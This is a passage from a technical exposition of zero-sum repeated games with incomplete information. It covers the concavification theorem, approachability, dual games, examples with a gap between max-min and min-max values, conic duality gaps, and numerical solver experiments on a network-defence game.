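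At p = 1/2, player 1 therefore gets 0 by hiding the state. Revealing it is no better, because player 2 would then play Middle in state 1 and Left in state 2. But cav u(1/2) = 1, and player 1 can guarantee this by choosing a row at random at the start and repeating it forever. Player 1 chooses Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. The probability player 2 assigns to state 1 then becomes 3/4 after Top and 1/4 after Bottom, and u peaks at these two values.

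A simple strategy for player 2 shows directly that player 1 cannot do better in the long run. Player 2 can play Right at the first stage, then Middle if player 1 chose Top and Left if player 1 chose Bottom. In state 1, player 1 gets 2 + 0 after Top and −2 + 4 after Bottom. In state 2, player 1 gets −2 + 4 after Top and 2 + 0 after Bottom. The two-stage total is always 2, and player 2 can repeat this strategy for as long as the game lasts.

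### Steering a vector of averages

Few games have such a convenient trick. For the general case, player 2 starts from a linear function that touches cav u from above at the prior. Its coefficients form a list l, with one number for each state, such that

p·l = cav u(p), and q·l ≥ cav u(q) ≥ u(q) for every prior q.

If player 2 can hold the average payoff in each state k to l_k, the expected average is at most p·l = cav u(p).

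Player 2 does not know the true state, but after each stage can compute the vector of payoffs that the stage would have given in each possible state. In 1956, David Blackwell asked when a player can force the average of such vectors towards a given set, whatever the opponent does. Such a set is called approachable. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, describes approachability as an analogue of von Neumann's theorem. A closed convex set is approachable exactly when the player, if told the opponent's mixed action in advance, can always respond so that the expected vector lies in the set.

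Elon Kohlberg used approachability to construct player 2's strategy. Let g be the average vector so far, and let e_k be the amount by which g_k exceeds l_k, or 0 if it does not. If there is no excess, player 2 may play anything. Otherwise player 2 divides the excesses by their sum, which gives a list of probabilities q, and plays an optimal action y of the non-revealing game at q. Whatever player 1 does,

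q·G(a, y) ≤ u(q) ≤ q·l.

So the next stage's expected payoff vector lies on the target's side of a plane that separates g from the target, and it moves the average back toward the target.

To measure the pull, let d_t be the distance from the average to the target after t stages, and let M be the length of the longest stage vector. Blackwell's argument gives

E[d_{t+1}²] ≤ (t/(t + 1))² · E[d_t²] + 4M²/(t + 1)²,

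and by induction the expected distance after n stages is at most 2M/√n.

In the two-state example at p = 1/2, the target is l = (1/4, 1/4). Suppose the players chose Top and Left in the first two stages, then Bottom and Right in the third. The average payoff vector is (2/3, 1/3), which exceeds the target by 5/12 and 1/12. Dividing these excesses by their sum gives q = (5/6, 1/6), so Player 2 now plays Left with probability 1/6. The expected payoff vector for the next stage is then (1/6, 0) if Player 1 plays Top and (0, 5/6) if Player 1 plays Bottom. Weighted by q, both give 5/36, which is below 1/4.

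Player 2 guards mainly against state 1 because player 1's total would be too high there. This makes sense even if state 1 is unlikely, so q is not a belief about the state.

Like the strategy from the dual game, the approachability strategy tracks one number for each state. The dual recursion is exactly optimal for a known number of stages, while the approachability strategy is only nearly optimal but does not depend on the number of stages. After 10,000 stages of the example, player 2 concedes an expected average of at most 0.27 in either state. The bound that Perchet quotes also covers realized payoffs. The probability that the average payoff vector is ever more than 0.01 from the target, from stage one million onwards, is at most 8%.

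The same method produces strategies with low regret. If each coordinate records how much better a particular fixed action would have done, steering every coordinate to 0 or below ensures that no fixed action would have done better in the long run. Renault proves a stronger version, in which the player also could not have gained in the long run by replacing one action with another at every stage where they played it.

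The theorem also holds if player 2 receives only signals about player 1's moves. Player 1's action may then depend on the state as long as player 2's signals have the same distribution in every state. In the example, if player 2 sees nothing, player 1 can always play the winning action, and the long-run value at p = 1/2 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. However, approachability becomes harder. Perchet gives a condition for convex sets to be approachable and uses it to construct a nearly optimal strategy for player 2. Perchet also shows that, with signals, one player may be unable to approach a convex set even though the other cannot keep the average away from it.

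### The proof by conjugates

De Meyer and Rosenberg's proof, in *“Cav u” and the Dual Game*, uses Fenchel duality. The conjugate of the n-stage value is the dual value w_n. In outline, the idea is to compare it with

V_n(μ) = max over p of [n · u(p) + p·μ].

Replacing u by cav u in this formula does not change the maximum, because every linear function above u is also above cav u. In Renault's game with partial revelation, for example, u and cav u differ at p = 1/2 but have the same maximum, 1. So we can use u throughout the proof, and cav u appears only when we take the conjugate again at the end.

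Since v_n(p) ≥ n · u(p), we have w_n ≥ V_n. For the other direction, let p attain the maximum in V_n(μ). This p is also the slope of V_n at μ. If player 2 plays an optimal action y of the non-revealing game at p, moving from μ to μ + G(a, y) raises V_n by about p·G(a, y), which is at most u(p). But an extra stage raises the formula for V_n by at least u(p):

V_{n+1}(μ) ≥ (n + 1) · u(p) + p·μ = V_n(μ) + u(p).

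So V_n nearly satisfies the recursion for the dual value, and w_n cannot be much larger than V_n. The approximation fails where V_n has a kink, but we can smooth the kinks with a total error of order √n, which tends to zero when divided by n.

Player 2 gets p from the slope of V_n, which depends only on μ and the number of stages left, so the argument doesn't use beliefs. It also doesn't use splitting or the geometry of approachable sets.

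### How fast the average value falls

The recursion for the dual value gives the exact values of the two-state example at p = 1/2:

| Stages | Total value | Average value | Total above n/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 9/7 | 0.321 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 43/28 | 0.307 | 0.286 |

The advice never to use the information applies only in the limit. With four stages, player 1's best opening is to play Top with probability 4/7 in state 1 and 3/7 in state 2, which reveals a little about the state.

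Renault proves that the average value never rises as the game gets longer if both players see all the moves. Player 2 can repeat an n-stage security strategy, ignoring everything that happened in earlier blocks, so each average in the table is an upper bound on the long-run value. In the game with partial revelation, the average value at p = 1/2 is 2 for one stage and exactly 1 for every longer game.

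To bound the error in general, we can again let player 2 know player 1's strategy, and therefore the belief. Player 2 plays an optimal action of the non-revealing game at the current belief. Player 1 can then get more than u at that belief only by making the action depend on the state, which moves the belief. If every payoff is at most M in absolute value, player 1's gain over u at each stage is at most M times the expected movement of the belief.

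The belief can't keep moving by large amounts. It is on average equal to its previous value, so the expected squares of its movements add up to its final variance. For state k, this is at most p_k(1 − p_k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average movement over n stages is at most √(p_k(1 − p_k)/n), and so

cav u(p) ≤ v_n(p)/n ≤ cav u(p) + M · Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √n.

In the example at p = 1/2, the upper bound is 1/4 + 1/√n. For five stages, the bound is 0.70 and the true value is 0.31.

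### The normal density in the error term

The constant in this bound is generous, but there are games where the error does shrink like 1/√n. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir studied one in *The Normal Distribution and Repeated Games* (1976):

| | State 1, Left | State 1, Right | State 2, Left | State 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom | −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

If player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose an action, the expected payoff is 0 in both states. Player 2 can hold the expected payoff of the non-revealing game to 0 by playing Left with probability (2 − p)/4. So u and cav u are 0 at every prior, and the error term accounts for everything player 1 wins.

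De Meyer's *Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* used dual games to explain why the normal density appears in that term. In this game, if player 2 plays Left with probability y, Top adds (4y − 1, 4y − 2) to the vector μ, and Bottom subtracts the same amounts. The difference μ_1 − μ_2 therefore rises by 1 after Top and falls by 1 after Bottom, whatever y is.

Let S_n be the sum of n independent steps, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. Then

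w_n(μ) = E[ max(μ_1 + S_n, μ_2) ].

This is true for n = 0. For the induction step, raising y makes Top better for player 1 and Bottom worse. Player 2 does best by choosing y to make the two moves equally good, and this y is always between 1/4 and 1/2. Each move is then worth the average of the two continuations, whether or not player 1 randomizes.

At p = 1/2, the best starting vector has equal entries, and

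v_n(1/2) = E|S_n| / 2.

The value v_n(1/2) is 1/2 for one stage, 3/4 for three and about 3.98 for a hundred. By the central limit theorem, S_n/√n approaches a standard normal variable, so v_n(1/2)/√n approaches 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which is the height of the normal density at 0. For any other prior p, the limit is the height of the density at the point that cuts off a tail of area p, for example 0.175 at p = 0.1.

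Player 1 can achieve the value by spreading information about the state over a long sequence of moves. If n is odd and p = 1/2, player 1 draws a sequence at random from those with more Tops than Bottoms in state 1, and from those with more Bottoms than Tops in state 2. Every sequence is equally likely when averaged over the two states, so the moves look to player 2 like tosses of a fair coin, and each reveals only a little about the state.

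### Discounting and uncertain horizons

With discount rate λ, the value also approaches cav u as λ goes to 0, with an error of at most order √λ. The error in Mertens and Zamir's game is again of order √λ. Replacing the steps of size 1 with steps of size λ(1 − λ)^(t−1) in the calculation gives a value of about 0.28 · √λ at p = 1/2.

If the state changes during play, the error can be much smaller. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* studies a state that follows a Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state fades over time. The discounted value then approaches its limit with an error of order at most λ · log(1/λ). For λ = 0.0001 and logarithms to base 2, this expression is about 0.0013, compared with 0.01 for √λ, although the actual errors also depend on unknown constants. The proof bounds how long the dependence on the starting state takes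 to fade. Whether the error bound is the best possible is an open question.

The same paper shows that if the chain starts from its long-run distribution, making the players more patient never raises the value. Sorin had already proved this for a fixed state. With more patience, player 2 has more time to use what player 1 reveals.

Players may also be unsure how to weight the stages. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) allows any weights that sum to 1 and never increase over time, and measures the distance between two weightings by their largest difference at a single stage. Neyman states without proof that every game with private information on one side has robust optimal strategies. That is, for any ε > 0, if a set of weightings is close enough together, each player has a single strategy that is within ε of optimal for all of them.

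Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers the case where every stage has a small weight. Neyman's result also covers cases where some stages have large weights and others have small ones. For example, the first stage might count for half of the payoff, with the other half spread evenly over either 10,000 or 20,000 later stages. These two weightings differ by at most 0.00005 at any stage. A player who wants one strategy for both has to do well at the first stage without spoiling the long game that follows.

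*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) shows that when no finite number of stages can affect the payoff, the max-min value is still the concavification of the non-revealing value, though the game may have no value.

### The limits of solved examples

The concavification theorem holds for every finite game of this kind, but the exact solutions depend on special features of the payoffs. In Mertens and Zamir's game, the random walk appears because player 2's choice does not affect the difference μ_1 − μ_2. If we changed the 3 in the first table to a 4, Top would raise the difference by 1 + y instead of 1, and the formula for w_n would no longer hold.

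The speed of convergence also varies too much between games to generalise from one. In the game with partial revelation, the error reaches zero at the second stage, while in Mertens and Zamir's game it shrinks only as 1/√n.

All of these games have two states, so we can draw u and see where to split the prior. Finding cav u at one prior may require values of u at distant priors, as with the peaks at 1/4 and 3/4. With ten states, the priors fill a nine-dimensional set, and searching it takes substantial computation even though each value of u comes from a small linear program.

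## Games whose max-min and min-max values differ

Every game we have solved so far has a value. Each game below violates a hypothesis of the theorems that guarantee a value, and its max-min value is strictly smaller than its min-max value.

### The larger integer wins

Each player names a positive integer. Player 1 gets 1 if their integer is at least as large as player 2's, and 0 otherwise. Abraham Wald described a version of this game in 1945. Holzman (2023) computes its max-min and min-max values in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*.

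The probabilities in any mixed strategy of player 1 sum to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is an integer n such that player 1 names n or a larger integer with probability less than ε. Player 2 can name n, so the max-min value is 0. Similarly, against any mixed strategy of player 2, player 1 can name an integer large enough to win with probability more than 1 − ε, so the min-max value is 1. This is the largest possible gap because all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

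The two values differ because neither player's set of mixed strategies is compact. The strategies "name 1", "name 2", "name 3" and so on have no limit, because the probability moves to ever larger integers. The convexity conditions of Sion's theorem do hold, since the expected payoff is linear in each player's mixed strategy. The theorem needs only one of the two sets to be compact, and capping either player's integers is enough to make the values equal. If player 1 may not go above 100, player 2 names 101 and both values are 0. If only player 2 has a cap, player 1 names the cap and both values are 1. Both values are also 1 if player 1 may name "infinity", which beats every integer and gives the ever larger integers a limit.

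If both players have the same cap, player 1 names it and wins the tie, so the value is 1 however high the cap is. If player 2 won ties, the value would be 0 for every cap. In the game without caps, the tie rule affects neither the max-min nor the min-max value, so we can't find these values by solving larger and larger finite versions.

Deleting some of the players' plans from a game gives a subgame. Holzman proves that, if every outcome is a win or a loss, the max-min and min-max values agree in a game and all its subgames exactly when no subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game. An earlier theorem of Hanneke, Livni and Moran also required the payoff table to have finite VC dimension, a measure of complexity from learning theory. A game that contains a copy can still have a value, as the version with infinity does.

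Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, instead change the definition of a mixed strategy. With ordinary probabilities, the chances of naming 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to the chance of naming some integer. Khan and colleagues require probabilities to add up only over finitely many mutually exclusive events. A player can then give every integer probability 0 and still name an integer with probability 1, and that integer will be larger than any given number with probability 1. With such strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. This does not determine the integer game's value, however, because in Wald's version, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, every number from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff.

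### Two battlefields

In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. The strategy sets are compact, but the payoff is discontinuous.

Each player divides one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 already has an extra half unit on the second. Player 1 sends x to the first battlefield and player 2 sends y. The larger force wins each battlefield. Player 2 therefore wins both if x < y < x + 1/2, and otherwise, apart from ties, each player wins one. After a constant shift, the payoff to player 1 is

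- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- 1 otherwise.

Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 by choosing x = 0 with probability 1/3 and x = 1 with probability 2/3. To see that player 1 cannot guarantee more, suppose player 2 knows player 1's mixed strategy. Player 2 can reply with a number just below 1/2 with probability 1/3, and with 1 with probability 2/3:

| Player 1's x | y just below 1/2 | y = 1 | Average |
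|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The −1 in the top row is wrong if x is below 1/2 but not below y. Player 2 knows the distribution of x, so they can choose y close enough to 1/2 to make this as unlikely as desired. The max-min value is therefore 1/3.

This reply doesn't work if player 2 has to fix y in advance, because player 1 could then choose x between y and 1/2 and get 1 against both of player 2's numbers.

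Player 2 can guarantee 3/7 by choosing y = 1/4 with probability 1/7, y = 1/2 with probability 2/7 and y = 1 with probability 4/7. Player 1 then gets exactly 3/7 from x = 0, from x = 1 and from any x between 1/4 and 1/2, and less from everything else. A player 1 who knows player 2's mixed strategy can always get at least this much, up to an arbitrarily small error, by choosing 0 with probability 2/7, a number just below 1/2 with probability 1/7, and 1 with probability 4/7:

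| Player 2's y | x = 0 | x just below 1/2 | x = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/7 |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3/7 |

So the min-max value is 3/7, and the gap is 2/21, or about 0.095. In both tables, the player who moves second gains by getting closer to 1/2 from below than the opponent does.

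The missing hypothesis is semicontinuity. For a fixed y, the payoff jumps from −1 to 1 as x passes y and equals 0 at the jump, so it is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. If both kinds of tie paid 1, the payoff would be upper semicontinuous, and the value would be 1 because player 1 would always win by choosing x = 1. If ties paid −1, the payoff would be lower semicontinuous and the value would be 0. Player 1 would choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and player 2 would choose 1/2 or 1 with equal probability.

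The gap also depends on how much extra force player 2 has. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* shows that the game has value 1/3 if the extra force is between 1/2 and 1, and value 1/2 if it is between 1/3 and 1/2. Between 1/3 and 1, the max-min and min-max values differ only when the extra force is exactly 1/2.

The same paper solves versions where players must choose from a grid of equally spaced numbers 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1:

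| Who must use the grid | Value |
|---|---|
| Both players, n even | 2/5 |
| Both players, n odd | 3/7 |
| Only player 1, n even | 1/3 |
| Only player 2, n even | 3/7 |

These values hold for every n ≥ 4, so a finer grid does not narrow the gap between them. When n is odd, no two grid points differ by exactly 1/2, so ties of the form y = x + 1/2 disappear. One way to restore them favours player 1 and gives the value 1/2, which is larger than the min-max value of the original game, although the change to the payoffs becomes negligible as n grows. Grid values therefore do not give reliable bounds.

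Khan and colleagues get a payoff of 2/5 with their mixed strategies if both players can get equally close to 1/2, and 1/3 if player 2 can get closer. They conclude that such a game is not fully specified until we say which large finite sets the interval stands for.

### A player who forgets

Suppose player 1 chooses Left or Right twice, but forgets the first choice before making the second. Player 2 sees neither choice and guesses Left or Right. Player 1's payoff is 1 if the two choices match and differ from the guess, and 0 otherwise.

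With a behaviour strategy, player 1 chooses Left with probability a the first time and b the second time. The expected payoff is ab if player 2 guesses Right, and (1 − a)(1 − b) if player 2 guesses Left. The product of these payoffs is a(1 − a) · b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Tossing a fair coin both times achieves this bound, so the max-min value is 1/4.

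If player 2 commits first, player 1 can choose the side that player 2 is less likely to guess both times, and so win with probability at least 1/2. Player 2 can limit this probability to 1/2 by guessing with a fair coin, so the min-max value is 1/2. The gap grows with the number of choices that player 1 must make the same way. With n choices, the max-min value is 1/2ⁿ and the min-max value is still 1/2.

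The payoff is not quasi-concave in behaviour strategies, and without perfect recall Kuhn's theorem no longer makes behaviour strategies equivalent to mixed strategies. A mixed strategy would make the two values equal with a single coin toss before the game. But *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) points out that mixed strategies require coordination between decisions, which implicitly assumes memory, and a player who cannot remember the first choice may also forget the result of the toss. Two teammates who each make one choice and cannot communicate have the same problem, unless they can agree on a coin toss beforehand.

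*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that when a game's max-min and min-max values differ, a max-min behaviour strategy is not an equilibrium strategy. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) relates the gap between the two values to ε-equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. If the payoff in an ε-equilibrium is γ, then player 1's strategy guarantees at least γ − ε and player 2's strategy concedes at most γ + ε, so the gap is at most 2ε.

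This holds for any two-player zero-sum game and any set of strategies. The game with two forgotten choices therefore has no ε-equilibrium for ε below 1/8, Sion and Wolfe's game has none for ε below 1/21, and the integer game has none for ε below 1/2.

Forgetting also makes the max-min value hard to compute. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that even deciding whether this value is at least 0 or at most −ε is complete for a class of problems of the form "is there a strategy that works against every reply?". Computer scientists believe this class is harder than NP.

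### Linear and conic programs with a duality gap

The integer game also shows that strong duality can fail for infinite linear programs. Player 1 maximises g, subject to naming t or more with probability at least g for every integer t. Player 2 minimises v, subject to naming s or less with probability at most v for every integer s. Both programs are feasible, but their optimal values are 0 and 1.

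A program with only two variables can also have a gap if its constraints are not linear inequalities. A conic program requires its variables, or linear combinations of them, to form a point in a given convex cone. In linear programming, this cone is the set of vectors with nonnegative entries. Another common choice is the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, which are the symmetric matrices M with z·Mz ≥ 0 for every vector z.

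For example, suppose we want to minimise x, subject to the matrix with rows

(0, x, 0), (x, y, 0) and (0, 0, x + 1)

being positive semidefinite. If such a matrix has a 0 on its diagonal, the rest of that row must be 0 as well. So x = 0, and the minimum is 0.

The multipliers in the dual program form a positive semidefinite matrix Z. If we multiply matching entries of two positive semidefinite matrices and add up the products, the result is never negative. Therefore

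0 ≤ 2x · Z₁₂ + y · Z₂₂ + (x + 1) · Z₃₃.

To turn this into a bound on x alone, we need Z₂₂ = 0 and 2Z₁₂ + Z₃₃ = 1. The inequality then becomes x ≥ −Z₃₃. But Z₂₂ = 0 implies Z₁₂ = 0, so Z₃₃ = 1 and the best bound is x ≥ −1. The dual optimum is therefore −1, while the primal optimum is 0.

The gap disappears if we replace the 0 in the top left corner by any small δ > 0. The constraints become δ · y ≥ x², y ≥ 0 and x ≥ −1. We can now choose x = −1 and a large enough y, so the minimum drops to −1, which equals the dual value.

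The difference is that the altered program is strictly feasible, meaning that some solution lies in the interior of the cone. One such solution is x = 0 and y = 1. If the optimal value is finite, strict feasibility guarantees that a conic program has no gap, while a linear program only needs to be feasible.

For games, this condition often holds automatically. *On the Equivalence of Zero-Sum Games and Conic Programs* considers games where each strategy set is a slice through a convex cone, just as the set of probability lists is a slice through the cone of nonnegative lists. The conic programs for these games never have a gap. We can also build such a game from any conic program and its dual. If the game's value is not 0, the programs are strictly feasible and have no gap, but if it is 0, there may be a gap. The minimax theorem therefore implies strong duality for all linear programs but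 not for all conic programs.

### Waiting for the other player to reveal

If both players have private information, the N-stage game still has a value because it is finite, but the infinitely repeated game with long-run average payoffs may not.

Chance draws player 1's type k and player 2's type ℓ independently. Let p be the probability that k = 1 and q the probability that ℓ = 1. The non-revealing value u(p, q) is the value of one stage if neither player uses private information. We write cav_p u for its concavification in p, and vex_q u for its convexification in q, the largest function that is convex in q and nowhere above u. Renault states the theorem, which goes back to Aumann, Maschler and Stearns:

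max-min = cav_p vex_q u, and min-max = vex_q cav_p u.

The order of the operations reflects who reveals information first. Suppose player 1 commits to a strategy that player 2 knows. Beliefs about k must eventually settle, so player 2 can wait until player 1 has revealed almost everything the strategy will reveal, and then decide what to reveal about ℓ. Waiting does not hurt player 2, because no finite number of stages affects the long-run average. If player 2 commits first, player 1 can wait in the same way.

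Renault gives an example by Mertens and Zamir with two rows and four columns. Each cell below lists the payoffs of one row against player 2's four columns:

| Types | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, ℓ = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1, −1 |
| k = 1, ℓ = 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| k = 2, ℓ = 1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| k = 2, ℓ = 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

Averaged over the types, Top pays p − q or its negative, and Bottom pays 1 − p − q or its negative. The four columns cover all four combinations of signs, so player 2 can make sure that neither row pays more than 0. Player 1 then picks the row with the smaller loss:

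u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

Player 1 therefore wants p to equal q or 1 − q, where the loss is 0. Suppose both types start out equally likely.

If player 2 reveals first, the belief about ℓ moves to some q. Player 1 can then split p = 1/2 into q and 1 − q with equal probability. The payoff is 0 at both, and u is never positive, so the min-max value is 0.

If player 1 reveals first, player 2 can always do some damage:

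- If player 1 keeps p at 1/2, player 2 reveals ℓ, and u(1/2, 0) = u(1/2, 1) = −1/2.
- If player 1 reveals k, player 2 keeps q at 1/2, and u(0, 1/2) = u(1, 1/2) = −1/2.
- If player 1 moves p to 1/4 or 3/4, player 2 can hold the payoff to −1/4 by hiding ℓ or by revealing it, and cannot do better.

The convexified function vex_q u(p, 1/2) is never above −1/4, so no other way of splitting p helps player 1, and the max-min value is −1/4.

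Renault also reports Mertens and Zamir's theorem that the average values of the N-stage games converge as N grows, and that the discounted values converge to the same limit as the players become more patient. The limit is the only continuous function f that satisfies

f = vex_q max(u, f) and f = cav_p min(u, f).

In the example, this limit lies somewhere between −1/4 and 0.

The introduction to *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* describes the result differently, saying that Mertens and Zamir showed that "the asymptotic value need not exist" in these games. But the same introduction uses "asymptotic value" for the limit of the finite-horizon values, which always exists by Mertens and Zamir's theorem. The uniform value may not exist. This is a single number that each player can guarantee, up to any small error, in all sufficiently long games.

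### Payoffs that depend only on the distant future

The max-min and min-max values can differ even if only player 1 has private information. In their 2025 paper on the max-min value, Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan study payoffs that are tail-measurable, meaning that changing the moves in finitely many stages never changes the payoff. Examples are the long-run average and a prize for the player who makes a certain move infinitely often.

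The game may have no stage payoffs, so u(p) is now the value of the whole infinite game when neither player knows the state. The max-min value is still cav u(p), which player 1 can guarantee as before by splitting the prior at the start.

For the other direction, we again let player 2 know player 1's strategy, and therefore the belief. Player 2 plays nearly optimally in the non-revealing game at the current belief, and restarts whenever the belief has moved by more than a small amount. The belief converges, so player 2 almost surely restarts only finitely many times, and the stages before the last restart do not affect the payoff. From then on, player 1's moves hardly depend on the state, so player 1 gets little more than u at the final belief.

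This reply does not give player 2 a security strategy, because it uses the belief. For long-run averages, player 2 could instead steer the vector of average payoffs, but that requires stage payoffs. Castellon Koltun and colleagues give a game where player 2 has no substitute. The players take turns choosing Left or Right, and the payoff depends on who plays Left infinitely often:

| Course of play | State 1 | State 2 |
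|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays Left infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only player 1 plays Left infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
| Neither player does | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of state 1. If neither player knows the state, player 2 can obtain an expected payoff of 2 − 3p by playing Left forever. If player 2 eventually stops playing Left, player 1 can choose between 1 − 3p and 0. So u(p) is 1 − 3p for p up to 1/3, 0 between 1/3 and 2/3, and 2 − 3p from 2/3 on.

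At p = 1/2, u = 0 but cav u(1/2) = 1/4. Player 1 can guarantee 1/4 by always playing Right in state 1 and tossing a coin in state 2 to choose between always playing Left and always playing Right. The overall probability of Left is 1/4, and Left reveals state 2, where player 1 gets at least 1. After Right, the probability of state 1 is 2/3, and player 1's expected payoff is 0 whether or not player 2 plays Left infinitely often.

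The min-max value is higher because player 1 can wait to see what player 2 does. For any strategy of player 2, let α be the probability that player 2 plays Left infinitely often if player 1 always plays Right. By playing Right for long enough, player 1 can predict with arbitrarily small error whether this will happen.

In state 1, player 1 always plays Right and gets −α on average. In state 2, player 1 plays Right until the prediction is reliable. If the prediction is that player 2 will play Left infinitely often, player 1 carries on and gets 2. Otherwise player 1 switches to Left forever and gets at least 1. The average in state 2 is at least 2α + (1 − α) = 1 + α, apart from the small error. At p = 1/2 the two states together yield

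(−α + 1 + α)/2 = 1/2,

whatever α is. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by always playing Right, which concedes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. So the min-max value is 1/2, twice the max-min value.

For other priors p, the same argument gives a max-min value of min(1 − 3p/2, 2 − 3p) and a min-max value of min(1 − p, 2 − 3p). The gap is largest at p = 1/2 and is zero for p ≥ 2/3, where player 2 does best to play Left forever.

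In a second version of the game, Castellon Koltun and colleagues count playing Left only if the player's long-run frequency of Left exceeds 10%. The max-min and min-max values stay the same, so the gap does not depend on a player being able to play Left infinitely often but very rarely.

### Using the bounds when there is a gap

The max-min value never exceeds the min-max value for any payoff function, so each player's guarantee remains a valid bound in these games. In the last game, player 1 guarantees at least 1/4 by tossing a coin, and player 2 concedes at most 1/2 by always playing Right.

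But player 2 can no longer derive a strategy from player 1's max-min problem. In Aumann and Maschler's game, the line that touches cav u at the prior gives player 2 a target payoff for each state. Here the corresponding line at p = 1/2 is 1 − 3p/2, so player 2 would try to hold player 1 to −1/2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. No strategy can do both, because it would concede only 1/4 on average, which is less than the min-max value. A line that touches the min-max function gives targets that player 2 can reach. One such line is 1 − p, which gives 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, exactly what player 2 concedes by always playing Right.

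A gap also changes how we should read a pair of computed bounds. In a game with a value, a strategy that guarantees player 1 at least 1/4 and a strategy of player 2 that holds player 1 to at most 1/2 cannot both be optimal. In this game both are optimal, so further computation cannot bring the bounds together.

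## Numerical experiments with primal and dual solvers

When a game has only a few stages and actions, a pair of linear programs finds both players' security strategies exactly. Long games and games with continuous actions need approximations, which researchers have tested on network defence, pursuit and American football.

### An attacker who cannot measure traffic

Li and Shamma tested their linear programs on a network with two channels, one with capacity 3 and one with capacity 1. Only the network (player 1) knows which is which. At each stage it sends traffic through one channel, while an attacker (player 2) either blocks a channel, at a cost of 1, or just watches. The attacker sees which channel the network uses but not how much gets through. If channel 1 is the better one, the payoffs are

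| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Use 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If channel 2 is the better one, the channels swap roles.

With three stages and an even prior, both players' programs return a value of 6.57, so both strategies are optimal. Li and Shamma also played the strategies against each other 5,000 times and got an average payoff of 6.58. This simulation checks the code but isn't needed to establish the value, since the two programs return the same number.

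An attacker who knew the better channel could block it with probability 2/3 and watch otherwise. The network would then get 5/3 per stage, or 5 in total, so its private information adds 1.57 to its total payoff.

To keep some of that advantage, the network uses the better channel with probability only 0.64 at the first stage. If it uses that channel, the probability falls to 0.56 at the second stage. If it has used the better channel at both stages, the probability falls to 0.4 at the last stage. In every other case, it uses the better channel with certainty at the last stage.

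The attacker begins by blocking each channel with probability 1/2, and then, with probability 0.54, blocks the channel it has just seen in use. If the network has used channel 1 twice, the attacker blocks channel 1 with probability 0.68, blocks channel 2 with probability 0.04 and watches with probability 0.28. An attacker who knew that channel 1 was better would do almost the same, although Bayes's rule, applied to the network's optimal strategy, gives a probability of only 0.84 that channel 1 is better.

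The budgets from the dual game explain why. If channel 1 is better (state 1), the attacker has already conceded 2.5 and 2.38 in the first two stages, which leaves about 1.69 of the budget of 6.57. Even a fully informed attacker must concede 5/3 (about 1.67) in a single stage, so the attacker has almost nothing to spare.

### Looking a few stages ahead

In the infinite game with discount rate λ, Li and Shamma have each player solve a truncated game at every stage, play only the first move of the solution, and then update the belief or the vector μ.

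Suppose that stopping after N stages changes the value by at most ε. A player who uses the truncated value to judge the future can then misjudge it by up to (1 − λ)ε, once in favour of the chosen action and once against the best one. The choice at each stage therefore costs at most 2(1 − λ)ε. Later losses count less, and adding them all up gives

2(1 − λ)ε/λ.

If payoffs are nonnegative, ε is at most (1 − λ)^N times the largest value of the game, so the loss shrinks exponentially with the length of the truncated game.

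For the network game with λ = 0.7 and N = 4, the truncated value is 2.24 and the formula gives a payoff between 2.21 and 2.27. Li and Shamma print a wider interval, from 1.96 to 2.59. Their simulated average over 100 games was 2.35, which is consistent with the narrower interval because the average has a standard error of about 0.1. The error is this large because stage payoffs range from 1 to 4 and the first stage has weight 0.7.

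A discount rate of 0.7 makes the problem easy, since the first four stages carry more than 99% of the weight. With λ = 0.1, the same formula gives a horizon of about 72 stages to reduce the loss to 1% of the largest value. A linear program for 72 stages with two actions would have more than 10²¹ histories. The bound is a worst case, so shorter horizons may do well in practice, but this experiment does not test that.

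### A long game in short windows

Orpa and Li deal with long games in which both players have private states that change during play. They split the game into windows of n stages, short enough for a linear program. Player 2 proceeds as follows:

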